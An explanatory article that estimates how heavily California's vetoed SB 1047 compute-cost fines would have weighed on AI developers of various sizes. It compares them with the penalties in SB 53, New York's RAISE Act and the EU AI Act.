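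Cloud prices can overstate what a developer paid to train a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as estimates based on the cost of hardware and energy. Most large developers own their chips or rent them under private agreements. If a training run cost a developer half the cloud price, a fine of 10% of the cloud price would equal about 20% of the run's actual cost, and four maximum fines would total twice the actual cost. The gap varies, however, and Epoch's two methods gave the same figure for Grok 4.

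The final training run is also a small part of a developer's research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and models that OpenAI never released. The bill based its fines on the computing "used to train the covered model", which most naturally means the final run, although the Attorney General might have argued for including synthetic data.

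If OpenAI had spent all of that 9.6%, about $480 million, on a single model, the maximum first fine would have been $48 million, or about 1% of its research computing spending for the year.

No model trained before Newsom vetoed the bill is known to have been large enough for it to cover. The first in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The fine would have applied only to violations from 2026 onwards, so developers' finances in 2026 matter more than their finances during the debate.

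### What a large developer could have paid

Anthropic's revenue grew from $400 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a leaked draft of its stock-market filing described in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026). At the 2024 rate, a $10 million fine would have taken about nine days of revenue, and a $100 million fine three months. But Anthropic stayed in business despite an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, so its funders were already covering a shortfall 80 times as large as the bigger fine.

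Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day. The maximum first fine on a $1 billion model would have equalled about 13 hours of revenue, and four maximum fines would have equalled about five and a half days.

A company's reserves are a better measure of what it can afford than its revenue, most of which may already be spent. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. But at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so $1 billion in fines would have taken less than 1% of that. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, fines would have used up those reserves only if the Attorney General had proved about 490 separate violations, each causing harm or an imminent threat,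 and won the maximum penalty for each.

Anthropic's operations also generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Its computing bills were far larger than any plausible fine. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If a company in that position fails, long-term computing contracts are much more likely to be the cause than a fine based on one training run.

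OpenAI could also have paid. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. A $100 million fine would have equalled less than a day's revenue at that rate.

### A developer with little money left

Whether a company with no sales could pay the fines depends on how much cash it has left after training. To pay the maximum for one violation out of cash, it would need 10% of the compute cost. It would need 40% for two violations, 70% for three, and 100% for four.

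A hypothetical startup that raised $150 million and spent just over $100 million on one training run would have slightly less than $50 million left. It could pay $10 million for a first violation, and could just about pay a total of $40 million for two, though it would then have little left for salaries. It could not pay $70 million for three. If it had raised only $105 million, a single maximum fine would have been more than it had left after training.

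So a first fine could bankrupt a developer, but only one with an unusual budget. If a startup divided its research computing spending as the companies in Denain and Wu's study did, a $100 million final run would mean total spending of about $440 million to $1 billion. A company that can raise that much can probably raise another $10 million to pay the fine.

Denain and Wu also studied MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing, 22.6% of it on final training runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. The final runs for all the models each company released in that period therefore cost about $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. Both totals are below the $100 million threshold that the bill set for a single new model, so companies of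 this size could have trained competitive models without facing the fine.

A startup could still put a much larger share of its money into the final training run than these companies did, because it could learn from competitors which methods worked and skip many experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found some sign of it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. With only three companies to compare, they drew no firm conclusion.

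### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The fine is hardest to predict for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, because the clause left open whether the cost of the original training counts. If a company spends just over $10 million fine-tuning a $100 million model, the maximum fine for a first violation is about $1 million if only the fine-tuning counts and $11 million if the original training counts too. The larger fine is more than the company spent on computing for the whole project. For four violations, the maximum totals would be about $10 million and $110 million.

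The gap between the two readings grows with the cost of the original model. If the original cost $1 billion, the maximum first fine would still be about $1 million on the narrower reading, but $101 million on the broader one. Few companies with a $10 million training budget could pay $101 million. The narrower reading is more likely, but the company's lawyers could not have promised that a court would adopt it.

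The bill would probably not have covered a $10 million fine-tune at first, because the fine-tuning also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Epoch's estimates for Grok 4 imply a cost of about $1 million per 10^24 operations, which would put the smallest covered fine-tune at about $29 million. If the original model cost $100 million, the maximum first fine for that fine-tune would be about $2.9 million on the narrower reading and $12.9 million on the broader one.

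The price of computing would have to fall by about two-thirds before a $10 million fine-tune could reach the operations threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that pace, the price would fall that far in a little under three years, though a $10 million fine-tune could reach the threshold sooner if the state lowered it.

### A violation that causes $500 million of damage

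Suppose instead that a developer's careless security lets hackers use its $100 million model to attack critical infrastructure, causing $500 million of damage. If a court held the developer responsible for the whole loss, the damages would be fifty times the maximum fine for a first violation.

The startup with nearly $50 million left could pay the fine but not the damages. Even if the court blamed others for 90% of the loss, the startup's share would be $50 million, which is five times the fine and slightly more than all its cash. Anthropic could have paid the full $510 million in fines and damages with about a third of 1% of its September 2026 reserves.

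The fine could be larger relative to damages for more expensive models. For a $1 billion model, the first fine could reach $100 million, a fifth of the same $500 million in damages. The maximum first fine would equal those damages only if the model cost $5 billion to train. For the companies most at risk of bankruptcy, those near the $100 million threshold, the main financial threat from a disaster would therefore be damages.

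### What later laws did with the penalty

In 2025, California's legislators dropped the compute-based fine in favor of a fixed maximum in SB 53, the narrower law that followed SB 1047. Before it passed, they cut that maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold for the law's main duties from $100 million to $500 million a year. Those duties mostly concern publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, so some of the reduction in fines reflects lighter obligations.

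New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, covering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (total sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that this power had just taken effect.

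The table compares a startup with a large developer. The startup has a $100 million model and no revenue. The large developer has a $1 billion model and annual revenue of $33.3 billion, the amount Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

| Law | Basis of the maximum | Startup's maximum first fine | Large developer's maximum first fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Compute cost | $10 million | $100 million |
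| SB 53 | Fixed sum | Main duties do not apply | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Fixed sum | Below the revenue threshold | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | Turnover, with a fixed alternative | €15 million | About $1 billion |

A fixed maximum fine is easy to predict, but one low enough for a small company to pay would matter little to a large one. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act protect small companies through revenue thresholds, which SB 1047 lacked.

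A turnover-based fine grows with a company's sales, whatever it spends on training. For a company the size of Anthropic, the EU's maximum is about ten times what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation. A company with large sales and larger losses could struggle to pay, because the fine is based on turnover rather than profit. The €15 million alternative, which sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, is also harder on a startup without sales than SB 1047's fine for a first violation would have been.

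A fine based on compute cost can burden a company whose model fails to sell much more than one whose model succeeds. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while Epoch estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. For a company growing that fast, SB 1047's fines would have shrunk relative to revenue each year, even as they rose in dollars.

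The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027, so no court has yet imposed a penalty under either. In early December 2026, the European Commission was still preparing to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting.
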